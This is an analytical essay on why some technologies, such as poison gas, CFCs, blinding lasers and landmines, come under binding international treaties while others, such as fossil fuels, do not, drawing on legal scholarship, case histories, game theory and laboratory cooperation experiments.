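# What Makes a Technology Susceptible to International Treaty Restraint

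## What treaty restraint means and which technologies have come under it

Treaty restraint is a binding agreement between states not to develop, hold, use or spread a technology, or to do so only within limits. France and the Holy Roman Empire agreed in Strasbourg in 1675 not to use poisoned bullets, and since the 1860s governments have negotiated over exploding bullets, gas, submarines, nuclear missiles, landmines and the chemicals in refrigerators. Some of the resulting agreements have lasted for generations, while others collapsed in the first war that tested them. Most technologies have never come under such an agreement. *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), a historical review for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, describes arms control as the exception rather than the rule.

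A technology is susceptible to restraint to the extent that its properties make states likely to agree on restraint and keep to it, other things being equal. Most research on the question concerns weapons and is called arms control, which the scholar Hedley Bull defined as "restraint internationally exercised upon armaments policy", a definition that Project Ploughshares' *Regulating new tools of warfare* repeats. Unlike arms control in this sense, treaty restraint requires a binding agreement and also covers civilian products such as fuels and industrial chemicals.

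### How a treaty binds a state, and how a state leaves

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, in force since 1980, sets the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "convention" or a "protocol" is also a treaty (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1980).

A state usually joins a treaty in two steps, signature and ratification. Once it signs, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose, at least until it makes clear that it does not intend to join. It consents to be bound when it later ratifies the treaty, often after a vote in its parliament. It becomes a party, with the full set of duties, once it has ratified and the treaty is in force.

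A party may leave a treaty as its terms allow, or at any time if all the other parties consent. If the treaty has no exit clause, a state may withdraw only where the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right, and it must give at least twelve months' notice. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland have left the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel landmines, with Poland's exit taking effect on 20 February 2026, according to Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026). Ukraine has instead declared the treaty "suspended" until its war with Russia is over. Legal experts, the UN and Canada object that members have no right to suspend it.

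### The forms restraint takes

A ban on use leaves states free to build and store a weapon. The 1925 Geneva Protocol forbade the use of gas and germ weapons in war. Britain, France and the Soviet Union declared that it would stop binding them if an enemy broke it, so in practice it worked as a promise not to use these weapons first, and states kept their stockpiles. A ban on possession, such as the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, goes further. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons, though they may keep agents for protective and other peaceful purposes.

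Numerical limits allow a weapon but cap its quantity. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the big naval powers limited their battleships, partly to avoid the cost of a building race. Limits on spread are meant to keep a technology from states that do not yet have it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-armed states, forbids every other member to acquire the bomb, and in exchange gives all members access to nuclear power. The exchange is necessary because nuclear technology is dual-use, with both civilian and military uses. A plant that enriches uranium for reactors can also enrich it for bombs. A phase-out sets a timetable for ending a product. The 1987 Montreal Protocol did this for ozone-destroying chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans.

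Limits on how a weapon is used seem easier to agree on than a ban, but harder to maintain. Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, observes that states that refuse to ban a weapon may still accept limits on its use. For example, states agreed to restrict incendiary weapons near concentrations of civilians, but these weapons remain lawful against soldiers. Scharre and Lamberth find that states tend to break such partial rules in wartime. States allowed submarines and bombers to attack only certain targets, then attacked the forbidden ones once at war. The detailed missile treaties between Washington and Moscow fared better, but they had only two parties and applied in peacetime.

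Some restraint involves no treaty. The Australia Group, whose members control exports useful for chemical and biological weapons, has no legal force, and the United States and the Soviet Union held back from deploying neutron bombs without any explicit agreement. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that legal status has little or no bearing on whether restraint succeeds. It is hard to be sure of this because the cases they compare differ in so many other ways, but their conclusion is a reason not to measure restraint by the number of treaties alone.

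### What counts as success

People call a treaty successful when many states sign it, when its members obey it, or when it makes states behave differently than they would have without it. A treaty often meets some of these standards but not others.

The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons is in force, but no nuclear-armed state belongs to it. *The Killer Robots Are Here* (Crootof 2015), a legal study of weapons bans, counts a ban as successful only if it is both enacted and effective at limiting use, so this treaty would not qualify. The study gives little weight to wide ratification if the states that make or use the weapon stay out. States may also comply with a treaty that barely restrains them. They have kept their promise not to put weapons on the moon, but few had any military reason to put them there.

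It is hardest to establish what would have happened without the treaty. When states agreed on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, many observers expected 25 to 30 countries to have nuclear weapons within a few decades, but only nine have them now. Scharre and Lamberth call this a tremendous success, and it may well be, though that depends on how accurate the forecast was.

The landmine ban shows all of these difficulties. By 2022, 164 states had joined, and members had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines. The United States, Russia and China never joined. Scharre and Lamberth suspect that many members, in the calm after the Cold War, felt they were giving up weapons they were not using anyway. Casualties have risen again. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, and blames new use, production and acquisition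 of mines. That figure includes victims of other explosives left over from war and covers countries outside the treaty, so it is a better measure of the remaining harm than of whether members comply with the ban.

### Why states fail to agree on what would suit them all

Suppose two rival states each choose whether to restrain themselves or arm with a new weapon. The numbers below rank the results for each state from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with State A's listed first.

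| | B restrains | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A arms** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to mutual arming (2 each), which costs money and leaves neither ahead. But each state does better by arming, whatever the other does. If B restrains, A gets 4 by arming and 3 by holding back. If B arms, A gets 2 by arming and 1 by holding back. The same goes for B, so both arm and end up with 2. This is a collective action problem, in which each party does what is best for itself and the group does worse than it could have. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, describes the military version, the security dilemma, in which a state buys offensive weapons for its own defence, its neighbours feel threatened and arm in turn, and both sides end up less secure.

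Restraint can still hold because states face the same choice repeatedly. Suppose the numbers are yearly payoffs, each state values next year's payoff at a fraction *d* of this year's, and any cheating ends the agreement for good. A state that complies gets 3 every year, worth 3/(1 − *d*) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 once and 2 every year after that, worth 4 + 2*d*/(1 − *d*). Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when *d* is at least 1/2.

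The threshold depends on the technology. If the payoff for arming alone rises from 4 to 6, as it could for a weapon that might win a war, *d* must be at least 3/4. If cheating goes undetected for two years instead of one, the original threshold rises to about 0.71. If the weapon is of so little use that arming alone is worth less than 3, states have no incentive to cheat and the agreement largely holds without enforcement.

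Real cases fit this reasoning fairly well. Scharre and Lamberth argue that armies hold back in wartime because they fear the enemy will respond in kind. They note that Germany used poison gas extensively in the Second World War, but never against powers that could retaliate with it. But the model leaves out a good deal. It treats the two sides as equals, whereas states often negotiate for advantage. Maurer cites the ten-to-six ratio in naval strength that the United States and Britain imposed on Japan between the wars. The model also has only two players, whereas nearly two hundred countries burn fossil fuels. Each keeps the benefit of what it burns and shares the damage with all the others, and ending the whole agreement to punish one violator would hurt everyone.

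### Existing lists of what makes restraint likely

Several scholars have searched the history of weapons law for properties that make a technology susceptible to treaty restraint. Watts, a law professor and US Army reserve lawyer, identifies six criteria.

- Effectiveness: states rarely give up a weapon that reaches enemies nothing else can reach, or that may win a war. Watts thinks this is probably the most important factor.
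- Novelty: the record is mixed. States accepted early limits on gas and on bombing from balloons, and resisted early limits on submarines and nuclear weapons.
- Deployment: states give up a weapon more readily before their forces depend on it. They banned blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, while campaigners against landmines needed decades.
- Medical compatibility: wounds that field hospitals know how to treat seldom lead to a ban. Fragments that do not show up on x-rays did.
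- Disruptiveness: established powers often try to outlaw weapons that threaten their position, and they nearly always fail, as the medieval Church did with the crossbow.
- Notoriety: public disgust, whether spontaneous or the work of campaigners, makes limits likelier.

Crootof looks only at bans and lists eight traits. Four describe the weapon: it causes unnecessary suffering, it cannot be aimed at soldiers alone, it is not very effective, and other means can do the same job. The other four describe the ban and its politics: clear and narrow wording, an earlier rule to build on, public concern, and commitment from enough of the right states.

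The eight traits do not carry equal weight. Crootof says that an argument from unnecessary suffering does not significantly raise a ban's chances, since advocates make it about nearly every weapon. (Scharre and Lamberth's summary of the list misses this and describes weapons that cause unnecessary suffering as more likely to be banned.) Crootof considers state commitment the best indicator of success, but it is hard to use as an explanation because it is very close to the outcome being explained. Crootof's finding about failed bans is more useful. Most of them tried to take away a weapon that was extremely effective and, at the time, the only means of achieving some end.

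Scharre and Lamberth group the factors that affect restraint under two headings, desirability and feasibility. Desirability is whether states want restraint, which depends on the weapon's military value weighed against its "horribleness", their term for cruelty, danger to civilians and threats to stability or the social order. Feasibility is whether restraint can work, which depends on whether the limit is clear, whether forces can keep to it in practice, whether others can check, and how many states must take part. Nuclear disarmament fails on desirability because the bomb, though more horrible than gas, is far more useful. States wanted limits on submarines but then found that submarines could not fight effectively within them, so those limits failed on feasibility.

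All three accounts put military value first and give some role to public revulsion. Watts treats disruptiveness as a sign that restraint will fail, while Scharre and Lamberth treat it as a reason states seek restraint. Both can be true, because a strong motive to ban a weapon does not ensure that the ban works. Checking compliance is central for Scharre and Lamberth, comes up in Crootof's discussion of clear wording, and is not among Watts's six factors. Watts also concedes that politics, culture, timing and even personalities may matter more than any feature of the weapon.

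A larger weakness is that the lists come from much the same few dozen cases they are then used to explain. Later events offer a modest test. In 2015 Crootof named the landmine treaty as a possible exception to the rule that states keep effective weapons. The five European states that have now left the treaty all border Russia, and they left after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine had made mines look useful again, which counts in favour of the rule.

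The lists also cover only weapons, so the following cases add energy and industry. The weapons outcomes mostly follow Scharre and Lamberth, with the landmine entry updated from Global Rift. Years are those of signature or adoption. In almost every case, states at least tried to agree, so the share of successes is not evidence about technologies in general.

| Technology | Agreement | Date | Outcome |
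|---|---|---|---|
| Poison gas | Geneva Protocol; Chemical Weapons Convention | 1925; 1993 | Mostly held, with some violators |
| Biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | Mostly held, with some violators |
| Blinding lasers | Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | 1995 | Held |
| Anti-personnel landmines | Mine Ban Treaty | 1997 | Large cuts in stockpiles; five European exits |
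| Bombing from the air | Hague Declarations | 1899; 1907 | Failed |
| Submarines | London Naval Treaty; London Protocol | 1930; 1936 | Limits on use collapsed in war |
| Nuclear weapons | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | Nine nuclear-armed states, far fewer than expected |
| Intermediate-range missiles | US–Soviet INF Treaty | 1987 | Held in the Cold War; ended in 2019 |
| Anti-satellite weapons | None; tacit US–Soviet restraint | 1970s–1980s | Held then; now under threat |
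| Ozone-destroying chemicals | Montreal Protocol | 1987 | Production almost ended |
| Mercury in products | Minamata Convention | 2013 | Phase-out under way |
| Fossil fuels | Paris Agreement | 2015 | No binding cap on fuel; use has grown |

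## Must the harm be visible first?

Horribleness, notoriety and public concern all appear on these lists, and all of them depend on people knowing what a technology does to its victims. A stronger claim is that states restrain a technology only after they have seen the damage. If that is right, restraint always comes too late for the first victims, and it may come too late to work at all. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and Neil Renic discusses it in a 2019 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). While a technology is new and easy to control, nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are clear, armies and industries depend on it.

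### Three grades of observability

Observability of harm is how far people can see and measure the damage a technology does, and trace it to that technology, before states decide. It comes in three grades:

- Traced harm has already happened, and people know the cause. By 1918 everyone knew what poison gas did to lungs and eyes.
- Measured harm shows up on instruments before anyone feels it, as a thinning ozone layer does.
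- Predicted harm exists only in theories, models or tests. Blinding lasers had got no further than this when states banned them.

Real cases can fall between the grades. Scientists sometimes measure damage years before they agree on its cause.

Whether a harm is visible is a separate question from whether anyone would catch a state that broke the agreement. Stratospheric aerosol injection, a proposal to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles about 20 km up, shows the difference. Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026), in *From Particles to Policy*, expect that instruments could measure the particle layer well enough to work out how much it cools the Earth. But winds would mix the particles of different countries within weeks, so a state that released more than its share might not be identified. They propose marking the particles with trace elements at the factory, which nobody has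 yet tried at scale. Three of the four authors work at Stardust Labs, and the proposal builds on its research on engineered particles.

### Poison gas

Gas is the best-known case of a ban that followed visible harm. German forces released chlorine near Ypres, in Belgium, in April 1915. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war and injured around a million more. Lena Trabucco, a scholar of military law writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that the gas clouds over Ypres exposed the weakness of existing law and led to the 1925 Geneva Protocol. The Protocol banned only the use of gas. States did not outlaw production and possession until the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which also set up an inspectorate.

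States first tried to ban gas before they had seen what it could do. At The Hague in 1899 they outlawed projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. The shells did not exist yet, and the American delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, objected that nobody could show them to be inhumane. At Ypres the Germans released gas from cylinders and let the wind carry it, which the wording of the rule allowed, and soon both sides were firing gas shells anyway. The 1899 rule failed, but the one states made after seeing the harm has mostly held, which is good evidence for the claim that the harm must be visible first.

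Two facts weaken the claim that harm must be visible first. The 1925 Protocol also banned germ weapons, which no army had used on any scale in battle, so that ban rested on predicted harm. And artillery killed far more soldiers than gas in the First World War, in full view of everyone, yet no government seriously proposed to give it up. Visible harm may have been necessary for the gas ban, but it does not explain why states singled out gas. The limited military value of gas explains more of that, since troops soon had masks and gas rarely decided a battle.

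### The ozone layer

The ozone case did not unfold in the order people often describe, with scientists finding a hole in the ozone layer and governments then banning the chemicals responsible.

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were popular in refrigerators and spray cans because they react with almost nothing near the ground. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that this stability would let CFCs drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light would split off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule (Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂), then loses it to a free oxygen atom (ClO + O → Cl + O₂). It can then repeat the cycle, so a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. With less ozone overhead, more ultraviolet light would reach the ground and cause more skin cancer and cataracts.

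| Date | What scientists knew | What governments and firms did |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 | Molina and Rowland publish their hypothesis | Nothing yet |
| 1978 | No measured loss of ozone | The United States bans CFCs in most spray cans |
| March 1985 | Models predict gradual losses over decades | Vienna Convention: joint research, no limits |
| May 1985 | British scientists report that spring ozone over their Antarctic station has fallen by more than a third | Talks on limits continue |
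| September 1987 | The cause of the Antarctic loss is still in dispute | Montreal Protocol: halve CFC production and use by 1999 |
| March 1988 | An international panel blames CFCs for the hole and reports losses over the northern hemisphere too | DuPont, the largest producer, says it will stop making CFCs |
| June 1990 | Scientists broadly agree on the cause | Members agree to end CFCs by 2000 |

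The negotiators in Montreal accepted that CFCs reach the stratosphere and release chlorine there, and that models predicted serious ozone losses if production kept growing. They did not consider it proven that CFCs had already done damage. In the preamble they wrote only that emissions "can significantly deplete" the ozone layer, with "likely" harm to health and the environment, and they called their limits precautionary. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later recalled in *Ozone Diplomacy* that the treaty was based on theory rather than firm data, and that negotiators set aside the Antarctic hole because nobody could yet explain it. Some scientists blamed polar winds, and others nitrogen compounds linked to the solar cycle. During the weeks when delegates met, research aircraft were flying into the hole from Chile. Their measurements, which showed high levels of chlorine monoxide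 where ozone was low, were released about two weeks after the signing.

In 1987, states agreed to halve a valuable product because of a prediction, which counts against the claim in its strict form. The hole probably still mattered, even though it was off the agenda. It was front-page news that delegates could hardly have forgotten, and it showed that the ozone layer could change much faster than models had predicted. Members agreed to a complete phase-out only after scientists had traced the damage to CFCs, and the substitutes that industry was by then developing also helped.

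### Bans on weapons that nobody had used

Weapons law offers a cleaner test, because campaigners have sometimes tried to ban a weapon before it had any victims. Sarah Percy and Neil Renic compare three such attempts in *A matter of time*, an article in International Affairs (2025). They call this ex ante regulation, meaning legal control of a weapon that does not yet exist or that armies have not yet used extensively. States must then guess at both the weapon's military value and the suffering it would cause, and weigh one against the other. A government that hopes to gain from the weapon can dismiss the harm as hypothetical.

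The earliest of the three is the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868. Engineers had designed exploding bullets to blow up ammunition wagons, but by 1867 they had versions that burst on softer targets, including people. Russia offered to give these up if others did, possibly to stop the weapon before it spread. Nineteen European states agreed not to use exploding bullets against one another. Britain, which relied on technology to make up for its small army, had insisted that the rule cover only the signatories, which left it free to use them in its colonial wars. Within those limits the rule has gone mostly unchallenged.

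Attempts to restrict bombing from the air were much less successful. In 1899 the Hague conference banned dropping projectiles from balloons, but only for five years. Balloons were too inaccurate to be of much use, and delegates expected steerable, more accurate airships soon. The ban lapsed, and by the next conference, in 1907, France, Germany and Italy had made progress in aviation and opposed an extension, which never won general ratification. Delegates settled for a rule against bombarding undefended towns "by whatever means". Italy carried out the first successful bombing from an aeroplane in November 1911, during its war with Turkey, and by 1918 all the major belligerents had bombed enemy cities. Jurists drafted rules in 1923 against bombing to terrorise civilians, but the major powers never adopted them. An American plan of the early 1930s to abolish bombers also failed, partly because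 some states feared that civil aircraft could be used to bomb instead. States did not agree on a set of rules for air attacks on targets on land until 1977, long after the destruction of cities in the Second World War.

Britain refused to join the balloon ban in 1899, when some of its soldiers hoped that bombs might make up for a lack of numbers. By 1907 it wanted the ban extended, because it had come to fear that aircraft would threaten its navy. The prospect of an effective weapon can thus win support for a ban from the states that expect to be its targets, which Percy and Renic take as a correction to the usual view that a promising weapon is always harder to regulate. That support did not save the balloon ban, however, which fits Watts's finding about disruptive weapons.

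Blinding lasers are the case in which a ban succeeded before the harm was visible. Armies already used lasers to aim weapons and measure distances, and by the 1980s experts thought they could also build lasers to blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban at a Red Cross conference in 1986, but it failed because most governments had never heard of such weapons and took them for science fiction. The ICRC then held a series of expert meetings, and Human Rights Watch and organisations for the blind joined the campaign. Much of the indifference ended early in 1995, when two laser weapons that could be used against people went on sale. Under pressure from Human Rights Watch, the US Department of Defense reversed its position and cancelled its research programme. In October 1995 states adopted Protocol IV to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. It bans lasers designed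 to blind permanently but, as the United States had wanted, does not cover eye injuries that soldiers cause by accident with lasers meant for other purposes.

The campaigners against blinding lasers had no victims to point to, so they linked the weapon to a harm people already recognised. In 1994 the ICRC published a pamphlet called *Blinding weapons: gas 1918 … lasers 1990s?*, which compared lasers to the gas used in the First World War. Others pointed out that medicine could not treat the injury, and that no state still used blinding as a punishment, although many executed people. Percy and Renic call this constructing shock. They draw on the political scientist Richard Price, who calls attaching a new prohibition to an old one "grafting". Grafting requires a suitable older prohibition. In 1868 there was little modern weapons law to build on, but the negotiators were governments and soldiers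 who needed to persuade only each other.

In a paper urging limits on autonomous weapons, the ICRC (2026) cites the ban on blinding lasers as evidence that preventive regulation can be effective. The ban is evidence that states can act on predicted harm, but they also expected these lasers to be of little use in battle, so they gave up little. Percy and Renic conclude that a ban has the best chance when a weapon seems to have little use and offends existing moral and legal norms.

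### Whether failed rules help later ones

Percy and Renic also argue that an early rule has value even if it fails, because lawmakers build new law out of old. Their best example is the regulation of bullets. In the 1890s Britain began making the dum-dum, which did not break the 1868 declaration because it expanded inside the body instead of exploding. Critics in Parliament said that it broke the declaration's spirit, and the government found this hard to rebut. At The Hague in 1899 other states banned expanding bullets, many of them because they expected the rule to hurt mainly Britain. Britain, worried about its reputation, had accepted the ban by 1907. The later ban on fragments that do not show up on x-rays is part of the same line of law.

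Their argument is harder to make for bombing. They note that France felt obliged to justify its first large raid on German factories in 1915 by saying that the factories made poison gas. The League of Nations cited the 1923 rules, which were never adopted, when it condemned the bombing of Spanish and Chinese cities in the 1930s. In 1963 a Tokyo court treated the same rules as customary law when it judged the atomic bombings. Price similarly argues that the norm against gas survived the First World War because the 1899 conference had already brought gas under the law.

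This has some merit, but it is difficult to test. If rules that work are evidence for acting early and rules that fail are groundwork, hardly any outcome could count against it. Nobody knows whether the rules of 1977 would have come later, or looked different, without the balloon ban of 1899, and bombing killed civilians on an enormous scale in the 78 years between them. Other scholars read the same history more pessimistically. Kempf (2026), in *International Law and the Problem of Modern Armaments, 1860s–1970s*, points out that new weapons kept overtaking the bans. Ordinary bullets already rivalled exploding ones in 1868, new designs soon got round the 1899 rule, and air forces later burned cities with incendiary bombs rather than gassing them. Trabucco adds that colonial powers claimed the ban on expanding bullets applied only to wars between European nations. The safest conclusion is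 that early rules can give later negotiators something to work with and have modest drawbacks, but should not be expected to hold back a weapon that armies badly want.

### Laboratory games about a threshold

Historical cases are few and differ from one another in many ways, but experiments can change one thing at a time. *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) tested whether groups would pay to avoid a disaster when they did not know exactly at what point it would strike.

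The players were 500 students at the University of Magdeburg, in Germany, in groups of ten. Each had €11 to spend on poker chips, which stood for cuts in emissions. A player's first ten chips cost €0.10 each, and up to ten more cost €1 each. Each chip bought paid €0.05 to every member of the group. If the group's total fell short of a threshold, each player lost €15. (Players also held €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody went home in debt.) Players first proposed a group target and pledged an amount, neither binding, and then bought their chips. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips. Others knew only a range around 150, and a computerised wheel picked the exact number at the end.

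Whether a player gains by skipping a chip depends on the width of the range. Suppose the other nine players buy enough to make the group safe if you do your part. If you skip one expensive chip, you save €1 and lose the €0.05 it would have paid you, a gain of €0.95. If the range is *w* chips wide, you also raise the chance of disaster by 1/*w*, which costs you €15/*w* on average. You therefore gain nothing by skipping as long as 15/*w* is at least 0.95, which means *w* is at most about 15.8. In wider ranges each player gains by skipping, although the group would still do better by buying every chip it needs.

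| Threshold | Average cost to a player of skipping one chip | Groups that avoided disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15.00 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | €1.50 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
| 140–160 | €0.75 | None | 55% |
| 135–165 | €0.50 | None | 46% |
| 100–200 | €0.15 | None for certain; 1 had a 7% chance | 18% |

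The results change sharply between a range of 10 chips and a range of 20, about where the theory puts the dividing line. Earlier work by Barrett and Dannenberg had found that uncertainty about the threshold for disaster destroyed cooperation, while uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no difference.

No player in the games had seen the disaster. All of them acted on a prediction, and most groups cooperated when it was precise. The games suggest that people can cooperate before harm is visible if they have a warning exact enough for each of them to know the consequences of one more step.

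Later experiments have used more realistic settings and produced more mixed results. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) reports an experiment in which 240 people in Australia played in groups of six over ten rounds. Each player started with $40 and stood to lose 90 percent of what remained if the group missed the threshold. Groups had on average a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster when the threshold was known to be $120, but only 42 percent when it could be anywhere between $0 and $240. Some of the groups facing an uncertain threshold received a surprise warning halfway through. A warning that narrowed the range to between $84 and $156 did not help (38 percent). One that narrowed it to between $108 and $132 clearly raised contributions in the second half, and the chance of success rose to 61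 percent, though with only ten groups in each condition that last difference could be due to luck.

Cooperation also depends on cost. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, by Hurlstone, White and Newell, reports a larger online experiment with 750 people in groups of five. It compared a threshold that took half of everyone's money with one that took three quarters. When players knew exactly where the threshold was, every group reached the lower one, but only 64 percent reached the higher one. When the higher threshold was uncertain, success fell to 28 percent. Groups that started with the lower target and then learned that the real threshold was higher did little better, at 28 to 36 percent, even when the warning was very precise.

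### What students can show about states

A student with €11 does not represent a government well. In *Elite Decision-Making and International Law*, Hafner-Burton warns that most behavioural research on international law uses students or other members of the public, and that the officials who make the real decisions rarely take part in experiments. Joshua Kertzer pooled experiments run in parallel on political elites and ordinary citizens, and found that the two groups responded differently to the treatment in only 19 of 162 comparisons. This result survived many further checks in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*. However, *Public and Expert Preferences in Survey Experiments in Foreign Policy* reports that US State Department employees were more opposed than the public to military action against democracies, and held stronger preferences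 about war and peace in general.

The use of students as players is probably a smaller problem than the design of the game. Students in the laboratory were equals who knew the odds, paid with money they had just received, and faced the consequences within the hour. Governments differ hugely in wealth and in how much they stand to lose, argue about the odds, answer to voters and industries, and can threaten each other with tariffs. Hurlstone and his colleagues caution that nobody knows how to match the sums and ranges in their games to the real climate. The games also reveal little about most weapons, where the danger comes from an enemy and there is no natural threshold beyond which everyone suffers at once. They can show that a mechanism works as the theory predicts when nothing else interferes. If ten students who can talk to each other fail to cooperate under wide uncertainty, it would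 be surprising if nearly two hundred governments found it easy, but success in the laboratory is much weaker evidence that states would succeed.

### Harm in plain sight

Even when harm has been traced to a technology, states often fail to adopt restraints or to keep them. Few weapons have better-documented victims than cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs that can lie unexploded for years. Yet Lithuania left the treaty banning them in March 2025, the first state to leave any humanitarian arms control treaty, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Explosive weapons devastated towns in Gaza, Sudan and Ukraine in 2025, but the main agreement on their use in populated areas is a non-binding political declaration from 2022, which 90 states have endorsed.

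Climate change is the largest example. In 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change called it unequivocal that human influence had warmed the planet, a much firmer finding than any the Montreal negotiators had in 1987. Yet the Paris Agreement sets no binding cap on fossil fuels. Hurlstone and colleagues note that countries have pledged less than their own goal requires, and that in laboratory experiments under this kind of uncertainty, people deliver less than they pledge.

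The threshold games suggest one reason, which is that governments can see the harm that has already occurred but not where the worst of it begins. The 2 °C limit in the Paris Agreement is a negotiated figure, and one well-known estimate puts the danger point for the polar ice sheets between 350 and 550 parts per million of carbon dioxide. The atmospheric concentration passed 350 in the late 1980s and is now above 420. Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that when the danger point is this uncertain, countries have to create a threat of their own, as the Montreal Protocol did by restricting trade with countries outside it. That is far harder to do for fuels that still provide most of the world's energy than it was for refrigerants.

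## Are the benefits already being enjoyed?

A state that restrains a technology may give up current or prospective benefits. A current benefit is military or economic value that the state already draws from the technology and would lose under restraint, such as the value of CFCs in refrigeration when the Montreal Protocol was signed in 1987. A prospective benefit is value that the state expects but does not yet have, such as income from minerals that may lie under the Antarctic ice.

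Much of a weapon's value depends on what the enemy has, so if two equal navies each scrap ten battleships, neither loses ground to the other. Most economic value does not depend on what others have. A country that stops burning coal loses the heat whether or not its neighbours stop too. A treaty that also binds other states therefore offsets much of what a state loses by disarming, but much less of what it loses by giving up a fuel. Even for weapons, this is true only if the rivals depend on them about equally, which they often do not.

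### Why giving up costs more than going without

Suppose a technology is worth $1 billion a year to a state that already uses it. If the state discounts future money at 5 percent a year, keeping the technology permanently is worth $20 billion today. Now suppose another state expects the same $1 billion a year from a technology that is ten years away and has a one in three chance of working. The delay reduces the $20 billion to about $12.3 billion, and the uncertainty reduces that to about $4.1 billion, roughly a fifth of what the first state's technology is worth to it.

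Giving up a technology already in use also costs money, because some of the investment in the factories, bases and training built around it is lost. It is also harder politically than forgoing a future technology. Companies, workers and regiments that depend on an existing technology know what they would lose and can organise to keep it, while many of the people who would gain from a future one do not yet know that they would. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that states delayed or dropped, and finds that restraint was easier when a working product would take a long time to develop, the payoff was uncertain, and there was nothing to sell in the meantime.

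The size of the gap, however, depends on how likely, how soon and how large the expected benefits are. If the second state were sure of getting the technology next year, the two values would be almost the same. A weapon that might win a war could even be worth more as a prospect than anything already in the arsenal.

### The more effective the weapon, the less restraint

*Aerial Bombardment* (Royse, 1928), a legal study of attempts to regulate war since the 1850s, is an early application of this argument to weapons. Royse concluded that international rules restrict weapons "in inverse proportion, more or less," to how well they work. The Hague conferences of 1899 and 1907 left high-explosive shells, shrapnel and torpedoes lawful. They condemned expanding bullets, which Royse considered inefficient, and bombing from free balloons, which nobody could steer. Rules on the care of the wounded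 succeeded because they helped every army and put none at a disadvantage.

The explosive bullet is the most telling case because its usefulness changed. When states banned it in 1868, no army had used it in war. Airmen in the First World War then found it valuable in combat between aircraft, and when jurists drew up rules for air warfare at The Hague in 1923, their draft allowed it for that purpose. Governments never ratified the draft, but it shows that experts were ready to reopen one of the best-respected bans in weapons law once the weapon had a use. *International Law and Totalitarian War*, written during the Second World War, says the rest of the draft failed for a similar reason, because by 1923 everyone had seen what bombers could do.

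Royse also noticed that the same rule can disadvantage one state far more than another. In 1856 the European powers abolished privateering, the practice of licensing private ships to capture enemy merchant vessels. The United States, which relied on privateers to make up for its small navy, refused to join unless navies also stopped seizing private property at sea. At Brussels in 1874, Britain objected to proposed rules on irregular troops because they would have favoured the continental powers with conscript armies. Each government was protecting something it counted on in war, and other states' compliance with the same rule would not have made up for losing it.

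One weakness of the rule is that people often judge effectiveness in hindsight. Maas warns that observers looking back at an abandoned technology assume it never had much promise. Examples include nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological weapons, and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. If a weapon counts as ineffective because nobody kept it, no case could disprove Royse's rule. A fair test needs evidence of what governments believed when they decided, which exists for privateering but is missing for many of the weapons on the usual lists.

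Royse's rule also treats how well a weapon works and how widely armies have deployed it as one factor, while Watts separates them. Watts describes widely deployed weapons as "prohibition resistant, but by no means prohibition proof". States sometimes accept limits on how they use such weapons, and occasionally they accept a ban. The efforts against landmines and cluster munitions both began around 1970 but did not produce bans until 1997 and 2008, respectively.

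### CFCs and fossil fuels

The best-known comparison outside weapons is between the 1987 Montreal Protocol and the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which set limits on the greenhouse gas emissions of richer countries. The US Senate approved the Montreal Protocol unanimously. Before the Kyoto Protocol was finished, the Senate voted 95 to 0 against any agreement of that kind. Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that both decisions followed from what Americans thought they would gain and lose. The table gives estimates for the United States, in billions of dollars.

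| | Benefits | Costs | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal, all members comply | 3,575 | 21 | +3,554 |
| Montreal, United States acts alone | 1,373 | 21 | +1,352 |
| Kyoto, all members comply | 12 | 325 | −313 |
| Kyoto, United States acts alone | 0 | 325 | −325 |

The Montreal figures are in 1985 dollars and come from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The Kyoto figures are in 1990 dollars, and Sunstein derived them from work by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. "Benefits" means harm avoided, and "costs" means what the country would lose by cutting back, so the second column measures the benefit the country currently enjoys.

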